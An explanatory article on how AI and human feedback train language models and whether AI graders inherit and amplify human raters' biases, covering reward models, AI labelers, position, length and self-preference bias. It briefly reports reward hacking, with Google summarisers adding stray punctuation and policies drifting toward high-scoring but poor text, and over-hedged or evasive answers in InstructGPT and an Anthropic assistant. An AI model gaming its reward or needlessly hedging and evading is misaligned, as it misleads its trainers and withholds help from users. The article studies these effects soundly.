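# Whether AI feedback inherits and amplifies the biases of human raters

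## How preferences are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those they chose. In a newer variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model makes some or all of the comparisons. Both methods are part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as the stage that mostly shapes style.

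Suppose someone asks a model at what temperature water boils at sea level, and it gives two responses, "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and "I believe water boils at about 100 °C at sea level, though you may want to check." Both are correct, but the second adds unwarranted doubt. If raters pick the first slightly more often, say 60 times in 100, their preference is harmless, even sensible, for this question. But if they also favor the unhedged response when the answer is uncertain and hedging is honest, then the ratings contain a preference for confident wording itself. The question is whether a model trained on those ratings learns that preference, and whether the preference becomes weaker or stronger in the process.

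Real pairs are messier than this one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), reproduces a pair from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who was president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to verify with recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, perhaps because the name was right, or perhaps because of the caveat or the extra length. The label records only which response the rater preferred. A model trained on thousands of such labels has to infer what the preferred responses have in common, and it may learn the wrong feature.

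### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers so that it would follow instructions, then used the result as the starting model for RLHF. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

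The policy then produced several responses to each prompt, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and a preference label records which response in a pair ranked higher. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these labels. It is a language model whose final layer, which normally predicts the next word, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Once trained, it can score any response, including those no person has read. InstructGPT's last stage of training, for example, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

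What ties the scores to the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. If the plain answer about boiling water has a reward of 1.2 and the hedged one has a reward of 0.8, the difference is 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the formula predicts that raters will choose the plain answer about 60 times in 100. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change the prediction, because a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

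Training uses the formula in reverse to infer rewards from choices. Each label contributes a loss of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser and large when it has the order wrong. If raters prefer the plainer answer 60% of the time over many pairs like the one about water, the average loss is lowest when the plainer answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model works as intended here, because it is trained to predict what raters choose, and the loss does not distinguish a preference for true answers from a preference for a confident tone.

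In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is, in its usual form:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily the penalty for moving counts. The penalty is needed because the reward model is a reliable substitute for the raters only on text like that it was trained on. Without some restraint, the policy can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty doesn't always prevent this. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained summarisers at Google with such a penalty, and the summaries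 still often ended in stray full stops or spaces. The team suspected reward hacking and removed the extra symbols before showing the summaries to people.

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r(A) with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for A to the starting model's. A bias in the labels still reaches the policy.

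Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without training the policy further. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good response, but Liu and colleagues point out that it also raises the chance of finding one that scores well only because of an error in the reward model.

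### When a model supplies the labels

In RLAIF, an AI labeler replaces the contractor who compares responses. The labeler is a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. Developers then train the reward model and the policy much as before. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, introduced the idea. In that work, a model labelled responses for harmlessness while people continued to label them for helpfulness. According to Lambert, RLAIF has since become a default method in post-training. Developers also prompt models in the same way to evaluate finished systems, and a model used for this is called an AI judge. Below, "grader" means any model that assesses responses, whether a reward model, an AI labeler or an AI judge.

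The first attraction of AI feedback is its price. In 2023 Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human one $0.67, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. The gap has widened since. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate about $1.30 for a human example and one to two cents for a synthetic one. The synthetic figure covers generating the conversation as well as labelling it. They based the human figure, which is rough, on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers.

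AI labeling also saves time. When a team changes its mind about what counts as a good answer, it can rewrite the AI labeler's instructions and rerun the labeling instead of briefing its contractors again and waiting for new labels. Bai and colleagues list this saving among their reasons for using AI feedback. They also hoped that AI supervision would still work once models outperform the people who check them.

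AI labels can also look more consistent than human ones. Banerjee and colleagues had a model judge each of their pairs 32 times, with the two responses in random order. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority verdict for helpfulness, and 88% did for summaries. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the first two compare a model with itself and the third compares different people. A model can also give the same wrong label every time, and Banerjee and colleagues warn that self-consistency does not show agreement with human preferences.

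### Random error and bias

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not bias. A rater who clicks the wrong button or skims a response makes errors in either direction, and these cancel out over many labels. Bias shifts labels in one direction, so it does not average out.

Suppose raters choose the plainer wording in 52% of pairs where nothing else differs. In a sample of 100 labels, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 5 percentage points, so this preference can't be distinguished from chance. In a sample of 10,000, the standard error is half a point, so the preference is four standard errors from an even split and a reward model can learn it. Collecting more data is the usual remedy for noisy ratings, but it also makes a small bias that raters share easier to learn.

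Random rater error shrinks the estimated difference in reward between two responses. If raters would favour the better response 90% of the time but a fifth of their clicks record the wrong choice, its recorded share falls to 74%. The reward difference that fits this share is about half as large, though the better response still gets the higher reward. Raters also sometimes disagree because they want different things from an answer, which is not error. The basic Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this kind of disagreement because it assumes that all raters share one set of rewards.

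When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they saved money by having a single contractor label most of the comparisons, so any one label was a weak guide to the team's preferences. To test how much the contractors agreed, they divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. This suggests that the models learned mostly preferences common to the whole team rather than individual quirks. It does not protect against a habit that all the contractors shared, such as one they took from their instructions.

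InstructGPT may have picked up a habit from its labelers in this way. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such over-hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, so hedged answers tended to win and the reward model learned to favour them. This bias is the opposite of the one in the boiling-water example, which suggests that raters don't always dislike doubt. Bai and colleagues similarly report that an earlier Anthropic assistant often evaded controversial questions, which they attribute to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Both are developers' explanations of their own models, and neither team reports varying the ratings to see whether the behaviour changed,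 so the mechanism is plausible but not established.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". This could be true because forty contractors have different tastes, which partly offset one another, whereas a single AI labeler applies the same taste to every pair in the dataset. But the rule is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and the cannonball answer suggests that human data are "low-bias" only compared with synthetic data.

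### Inheritance and amplification

An inherited bias is a systematic preference in a grader that one can trace to the human judgements it learned from. Tracing it is hard because, if raters and a grader both favour long answers, the grader may have learned this from the raters or got it elsewhere. A stronger test than noting the match would be to train some graders on ratings that show the preference and others on ratings that don't, then compare the results.

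"Amplification" has two meanings, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish. Amplification by the grader means that a grader favours a feature more strongly than human raters do on the same pairs. For example, human raters might choose the plain version in 55% of pairs, while an AI labeler chooses it in 70%.

Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 55% of the time, and a reward model gives every plain version a reward 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference correctly predicts the 55% rate. Yet the plain version gets the higher score in 100% of pairs. Whether the reward model has reproduced the raters' preference or greatly exaggerated it therefore depends on whether its scores are converted to probabilities or used only to pick the better answer.

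Amplification by training means that the policy shows a feature more often after training on a reward than before. For example, plain statements might rise from 40% of its answers to 60%.

Amplification by the grader and amplification in the trained policy have to be measured separately, because either can occur without the other. A reward model that exactly reproduces the raters' 55% lean can still cause a large shift in the policy, because training pushes towards whatever scores higher. A grader that greatly exaggerates the lean may barely change the policy if the penalty for moving is heavy or if the policy rarely writes the favoured wording in the first place. A shift in the policy is also not always a fault, since fewer answers would need a hedge if training also made them more accurate.

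## How an AI model labels a pair of responses

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 as their AI labeler. Google had trained it to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, and the team didn't train it further for labeling. Their procedure turns a pair of responses into two probabilities that sum to one. Many newer methods keep most of its steps.

### From prompt to soft label

The prompt has up to four parts. The first is a preamble that sets the task. The short version tells the model that it is an expert rater of summaries and should output 1 or 2. The long version also defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in the kind of detail that human annotators usually get, so a preference written into human rating instructions could also reach an AI labeler through the preamble. The second part, which is optional, is a few worked examples. The third is the source text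 and the two candidate summaries. The last is the ending "Preferred Summary=", which the model completes with the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Lee and colleagues did not simply take whichever number the model wrote. They read off the log-probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2", here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and applied the softmax function:

P(1) = e^(ℓ₁) / (e^(ℓ₁) + e^(ℓ₂))

Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.42 and "2" a probability of 0.18. The softmax ignores all other tokens and yields 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18), or 0.70, for the first response.

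The model then judges the pair again with the order reversed. Suppose response A got 0.70 when it came first and 0.50 when it came second. The average is 0.60, so the label is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. This is a soft label, unlike a hard label, which names a single winner.

The labeler can also give its reasoning before it chooses. The researchers first end the prompt with a request to discuss the two summaries. They then append the model's explanation, add the usual ending, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. On summaries, this raised the share of labels that matched the human choice from 76.1% to 77.5% with the short preamble, and from 77.4% to 78.0% with the long one. The explanations were sometimes wrong, as when the model marked a summary down for claiming that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, which the summary didn't claim. Averaging over 16 explanations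 lowered the share of matching labels to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how randomly the model sampled them.

A reward model can learn from a soft label directly. Write d for the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B). The cross-entropy loss for the example is then

−0.6 × log σ(d) − 0.4 × log(1 − σ(d))

and it is lowest at d ≈ 0.41, the same difference that human labels split 60 to 40 produce. So one soft label can carry as much information about the strength of a preference as a large batch of human clicks, provided that the labeler's 0.60 means what a 60% share of raters means.

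The labeler's figure is the probability of a token, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the share of people who would choose each response. Bai and colleagues found their labeler's probabilities reasonably well calibrated, meaning that options it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. But they checked this on questions whose correct answers the researchers had set beforehand. A model's probabilities could be well calibrated on those questions and still be far from the share of people who prefer a plain answer to a hedged one.

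AI labels lose some of the information about human preferences that human labels carry. Lee and colleagues tested reward models on human choices held out from training. Models trained on human labels gave the preferred summary the higher score in 79.3% of pairs, compared with 74.2% for those trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. The models trained on human labels had an advantage because the test data came from the same source as their training labels.

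### Position bias

The second run swaps the order because language models often favour a response for its position in the prompt. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, which means it picked a different summary each time. The smallest did so in 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose whichever summary came first, while the smallest nearly always chose whichever came second.

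The order of the responses still affects newer models' verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs and found that when the two responses swapped places, the verdict failed to swap with them 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a similar spread between models on SummEval, a dataset of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on order, of which 794 favored the second summary and one favored the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142, which split 68 to 38, and the rest followed no clear pattern. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect is strongest when the two responses are close in quality.

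Averaging the two orders works well if position raises a response's chances in one order by as much as it lowers them in the other. If position dominates, the average is still fair but reflects little of the labeler's preference about content. For example, a response that gets 0.98 in first place and 0.04 in second averages 0.51. Averaging is nonetheless standard, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal text, still uses it. Some developers instead train the labeler by rewarding it for giving the same verdict in both orders.

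Swapping the order of the two responses and averaging the results does not reduce the model's preference for features such as length or a confident tone. A response keeps these features when it moves to second place, so the preference remains in the average.

### Hard, soft and clamped labels

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues framed the labeler's task as a multiple-choice question. The prompt contains a conversation, a written principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which they found made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout. Drawing at random keeps the quirks of any one principle's wording out of most labels,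 but it doesn't remove a bias that all 16 share.

The team again used the normalised probabilities of (A) and (B) as soft labels. When it replaced them with hard labels of 1 and 0, the trained models were much worse.

In a set of 1,000 pairs, people prefer the plain answer to the hedged one 55% of the time. If one person labels each pair, about 550 labels favour the plain answer, and a reward model trained on them learns a small difference of 0.2 between the two answers' scores. An AI labeler that has learned this split perfectly and returns 0.55 for every pair produces the same difference. But if the developers keep only the labeler's more probable choice, all 1,000 labels favour the plain answer. The loss then keeps falling as the difference grows, so the reward model learns as large a difference as its training allows.

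This is amplification by the grader, since the labeler's probabilities were exactly right and rounding them caused all of the distortion. Developers could avoid it without soft labels by drawing each hard label at random, with a 55% chance of choosing the plain answer.

The same thing happens to human data when developers keep only the majority choice of several raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the individual ratings behind two such datasets. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Much of this disagreement was a matter of taste. Differing views about length contributed to 38% of the disagreements the researchers examined by hand in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

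AI judges and reward models mostly treated pairs that divided human raters like pairs on which the raters agreed. On MultiPref, an AI judge that was allowed to call a tie picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). Reward models also predicted similar differences between responses on contested and agreed pairs. This held even when Zhang and colleagues trained them on every individual rating, so hard majority labels can't fully explain it. Individual ratings from a few people per pair may be too little data for a model to learn which questions divide them.

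Soft labels convey less about how close two responses are when the labeler reasons first. Its explanation usually names the winner, and the probability that follows is then close to 0 or 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this effect in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had GPT-4o compare responses from RewardBench, a set of pairs with known preferred answers. Its verdict on a scale from 0 to 1 had an average standard deviation of 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, so the labels produced with reasoning did little more than pick a winner. This is compatible with Google's finding that reasoning improved agreement with human choices, because a labeler can pick the right winner more often while conveying less about how close the contest was.

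Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping the probabilities, so that anything above 60% became 60% and anything below 40% became 40%. Clamping at 20% and 80% had helped slightly, but the tighter range helped more. Without clamping, the trained models drifted towards more extreme responses. The team describes these as qualitative impressions, so they are weak evidence for those particular numbers.

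Clamping a label from 0.98 to 0.60 reduces the score difference a reward model needs to fit it from about 3.9 to 0.41. This limits how strongly each label influences the reward model, but it doesn't change which response the label favours. If a labeler chose the longer answer in every pair, its clamped labels would still all favour the longer one.

### What agreement with human labels hides

Developers usually check an AI labeler by measuring how often it prefers the same response as a human rater. Lee and colleagues reported 78% agreement for their best prompt on summaries. Earlier estimates of how often human annotators agreed with one another on the same summary dataset were 73–77%, so the labeler looks about as good as another person.

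The comparison makes the AI model look somewhat better than it is. For the summaries, the researchers kept only pairs where the annotator was highly confident, and these are probably easier than the pairs behind the human figure. The measure also converts soft labels to hard ones, so a label of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99.

A more serious problem is that the agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. For example, people might choose the longer answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs that differ in length, and two labelers might each agree with them on 780 pairs. When they disagree with people, one labeler picks the longer answer half the time, while the other almost always picks it.

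| | Errors split evenly | Errors favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 78% | 78% |
| Chose the longer answer where people chose the shorter | 110 of 400 | 210 of 400 |
| Chose the shorter answer where people chose the longer | 110 of 600 | 10 of 600 |
| Chose the longer answer overall | 600 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |

The two labelers have identical agreement scores, but the first would keep the human preference for longer responses at 60%, while the second would raise it to 80%.

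Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found a real case of this in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to judge pairs of conversations from a dataset that Anthropic had collected from human raters. The models mostly agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but much less with those who had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured this bias by taking each model's error rate where people chose the shorter conversation and subtracting its error rate where they chose the longer. The difference was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. In the table above, it would be 0.51 for the labeler that favours length and 0.09 for the other.

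That 0.09 shows that the measure needs careful interpretation, since it can be above zero even for a labeler that chooses long answers exactly as often as people do. The same number of errors is a larger share of the smaller group of pairs. Saito's data had a single human label per pair, and people in it also tended to prefer longer responses. When people have that tendency, a label favoring the shorter response is more likely to be a mistake, and a labeler that disagrees with it may be right. This could explain some of the reported gap, though the measure still shows a pattern that can't be seen in the agreement rate alone.

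The direction of length bias also depends on the labeler. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Two labelers that agree with human raters equally often could therefore push a policy in different directions, one towards longer answers and the other towards shorter ones.

A labeler can also score higher on agreement by sharing the raters' biases, and this weakness of the measure matters more for inherited bias. If raters favour long answers regardless of quality, a labeler that does the same will match them more often. A developer who chooses between prompts by how often the resulting labels match people's may therefore select for that bias.

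Some newer judges are trained directly to agree with people. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes the common method, in which the model reads both responses, reasons in writing and names a winner, earning a reward of 1 if people preferred that response and 0 if they didn't. People split 55 to 45 between the plain and hedged answers, so a judge that always names the plain answer earns 0.55 on average. A judge that names it 55% of the time, as people do, earns 0.55² + 0.45², or about 0.51. The reward therefore favours a judge that turns a slight majority into a unanimous verdict, at least on pairs that it cannot tell apart in some other way.

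### Scores and rubrics

Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither pairs nor a reward model. The labeler reads one response and rates it from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The researchers take the probability of each possible score and compute the weighted average. If the model puts 0.5 on a score of 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9, the result is

0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.7

They then rescale the score to run from −1 to 1. A linear rescaling turns 7.7 into 2 × (7.7 − 1)/9 − 1, or about 0.49, which is the policy's reward. One reason to score responses directly is that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses drift away from those it was trained on.

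Averaging preserves information that the single most likely score would lose. In the example, the most likely score is 7, so using it alone would treat the response the same as one the labeler is certain deserves a 7. Wang and colleagues found that the average picked the correct response more often than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because single scores produce many ties. But a finer score reflects slight biases as well as slight differences in quality. If a hedge lowers an answer's score by a tenth of a point, the reward includes that difference.

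Scoring responses individually also takes fewer judgements in training, where the policy often writes several responses to each prompt. Scoring eight responses takes eight judgements, whereas comparing all pairs takes 28, or 56 if the model judges each pair in both orders. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open language model, reduces the number of comparisons by comparing every response with one fixed reference answer.

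The judge may itself be trained on AI labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, score responses from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some learned to output a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning, and were then trained with a reward that fell with the square of their error, so a score off by three points still earned 0.89 out of 1. As at Google, the reward for the policy was the probability-weighted average of the judge's possible scores. No human label enters this process directly, so any human preferences reflected in the small judge's scores must come through the large model or from the small model's own earlier training.

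Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt, and combine its verdicts on each criterion into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, where no checker can mark an answer right or wrong. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medicine and science, OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

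*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives a formula for turning the judge's verdicts into a reward. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights. Suppose naming the right drug has a weight of 5, giving the dose has a weight of 3, and making an unsupported claim has a weight of −2. An answer that names the right drug, omits the dose and makes an unsupported claim scores (5 − 2)/8, or about 0.38.

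A rubric leaves the judge less room to rely on a general impression, and critics can read the criteria and object to them, but it doesn't remove the judge's biases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias here too, with verdicts shifting according to the order of the criteria and of the score options. Longer answers may also gain an advantage because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. One precaution, from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), is to have several frontier models apply the rubric and to train the judge on the median of their verdicts. The median filters out one model's unusual verdicts but keeps any bias that most of the models share.

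Human preferences can also shape the criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a rubric and another uses it to choose between two responses. The training reward depends on whether that choice matches a recorded preference label. If those labels favoured long answers, a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" would help the system match them, and the bias towards length would become a written standard of quality.

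## Where a grader's preferences come from

Human judgements can influence a grader's preferences through five routes: the comparisons used to train a reward model, an AI labeler's earlier training on human preferences, the choice of the labeler's prompt, written principles and rubrics, and a language model's pretraining text. A grader can pick up the same preference through several of these routes. The source matters because correcting the ratings won't remove a preference the grader already had. Some graders also have preferences that no rater seems to have taught them, such as a preference for their own writing.

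### Five ways for human taste to reach a grader

The conditions in which people rate answers may affect what a reward model learns from their preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to reward different answers. They treat the recorded preference as an average over raters' states. If rested raters choose the plain answer 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 60% of the time, and strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the plain answer wins 54% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same workforce won't correct this, and neither will checking whether raters agree if they all work under the same conditions. The effect is a hypothesis that has not been measured, though the paper includes a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation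 rather than from ranking answers.

A reward model doesn't learn raters' tastes if they differ from person to person and cancel out, or if the two responses in each pair never differ in the relevant feature.

An AI labeler may itself have been trained on human preference ratings, which may have been collected years earlier by another company under different instructions. RLHF rewards a model for writing answers that raters like, not for choosing such answers when comparing two. The same network does both, so the raters' tastes may well carry over into its labels, but only measurement can show that they do. Developers can prevent this by using a labeler without preference training.

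Human preferences can also enter through the text that a labeler compares. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in Constitutional AI, a model that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF to be helpful wrote the first answers to provocative prompts, then revised them to fit the principles. Raters' preferences about helpfulness were therefore present before any AI labeling began.

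Human raters' preferences also reach the AI labeler through its prompt, because developers often keep the prompt that best reproduces human labels. Lee and colleagues tried 11 prompts for summaries and 10 each for helpful and harmless dialogue, and used the best one for each task. They used a long preamble with reasoning for summaries, a short preamble with reasoning for helpfulness, and a short preamble with two worked examples for harmlessness. Compared with the simplest prompt, these raised agreement with people by 1.9, 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively.

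Gains this small could come entirely from copying people's mistakes. Suppose raters chose a longer but worse answer in 100 of 1,000 pairs. A prompt that leads the labeler to repeat 60 of those mistakes instead of 30 gains three points of agreement, which is more than Google's team got from any of its choices. The team also trained two policies that differed only in how closely their labels matched human ones, and people preferred the policy with the closer match. But the people who judged the policies may have shared the raters' tastes, so this doesn't show that the labels were otherwise better. To avoid selecting for shared mistakes, developers could choose the prompt by testing candidates on questions with known answers, or on pairs matched for length and tone.

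People also write down their preferences as principles or rubrics. The designers choose the wording, but the model has to interpret it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that a model's judgement of whether a principle applies draws on its pretraining data. A model deciding whether an answer is "harmful" therefore relies on how the word is used in that data, which may not be what the designers meant. In a variant called Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model extracts the principles from human annotations, so a bias in the annotations could become a principle.

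Narrow criteria leave less room for a grader's own preferences. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) advises rubric writers to use criteria that are either true or false, cover one point each and contain everything the judge needs. "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" meets this standard, while "the response must be accurate" is too vague. The Ottawa criterion gives a judge little reason to reward an answer for sounding confident. Someone still has to choose the criteria, though. *Rubrics as Rewards* recommends covering completeness and style as well as accuracy, which again leaves room for preferences.

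Pretraining text includes reviews, marking guides and arguments about good writing, so a model can learn what people admire without seeing any preference labels. Only changing the text would prevent this entirely. Later training on preference labels can weaken what the model learned, but experiments on reward models show that some of it can survive.

### Google's labeler as a test case

The PaLM 2 labeler that Lee and colleagues used had gone through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning, so it helps to separate these sources. If its labels favoured confident answers, RLHF of the labeler could not be the reason.

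Several other explanations would remain. The team's choice of prompts and its detailed preamble could have brought in raters' tastes. The labeler had also learned from pretraining text, and its instruction tuning may have passed on the tastes of whoever wrote the example answers. So the experiment rules out RLHF as a source of human preferences, but not human influence in general. The preferences of a labeler made from a finished chatbot would be harder to trace, since RLHF would be a possible source too.

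Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback may transfer a labeler's biases to its labels and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them. They did not trace any particular bias through their own system.

### Preference for one's own writing

Some preferences of graders have no obvious counterpart in the ratings. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised 2,000 news articles, half from XSUM and half from CNN/DailyMail, two datasets that include human-written summaries. Each model then chose between one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

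All three models favored their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. The researchers had no human ratings of these summaries, but the models' scores alone show that they weren't all applying the same standard. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average score of 0.7 against those of GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against those of GPT-4. If both applied the same standard, the two scores would add up to 1. In the experiment, the sum was above 1 for each pair of models.

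The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by the two other models and by people. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90% accurate. The models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, followed the same trend.

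The researchers also labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, even when the label was wrong. On CNN/DailyMail, and for Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could have moved both scores together.

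A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases where a model's own answer was objectively better from those where it was worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly when the judge had got the question wrong. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong, but favoured their own answers more when they did. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. These results depend on one answer being objectively better, so they are less informative about a preference for one tone over another.

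In RLAIF, the policy usually writes both responses in a pair, so a labeler can't choose its own text over another model's. This is true even when the labeler and the starting policy are the same model, as in one of Google's experiments, because both responses are equally its own. Self-preference could still matter if it makes the labeler choose the response closer to how it would normally write.

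Human raters may have helped to cause GPT-4's preference for its own writing. If preference training taught a model both to write in a certain style and to favour that style, then the model prefers its own text partly because raters rewarded that style. It would still be a stretch to call this an inherited bias, since raters have no reason to favour GPT-4's writing as such.

### Judges and the models they helped to train

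A judge may also favour other models trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models on two standard benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

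For each pair of judges, the researchers measured the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of both judges' win rates for that student. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The final score averages this excess over the two students.

| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
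|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in the pairs that included Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama, so having trained a student doesn't always make a judge favour it. The score also measures only how much the judges disagree, so without human ratings we can't tell from it which judge was right about a student.

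The researchers examined the GPT-4o and Gemini pair more closely, using the Mistral students. When they replaced the judges with others from the same series as the models that wrote the training answers, such as GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4o, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With older models from the same families, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 2.8%. Mixing in training answers from other sources reduced the bias roughly in proportion to their share.

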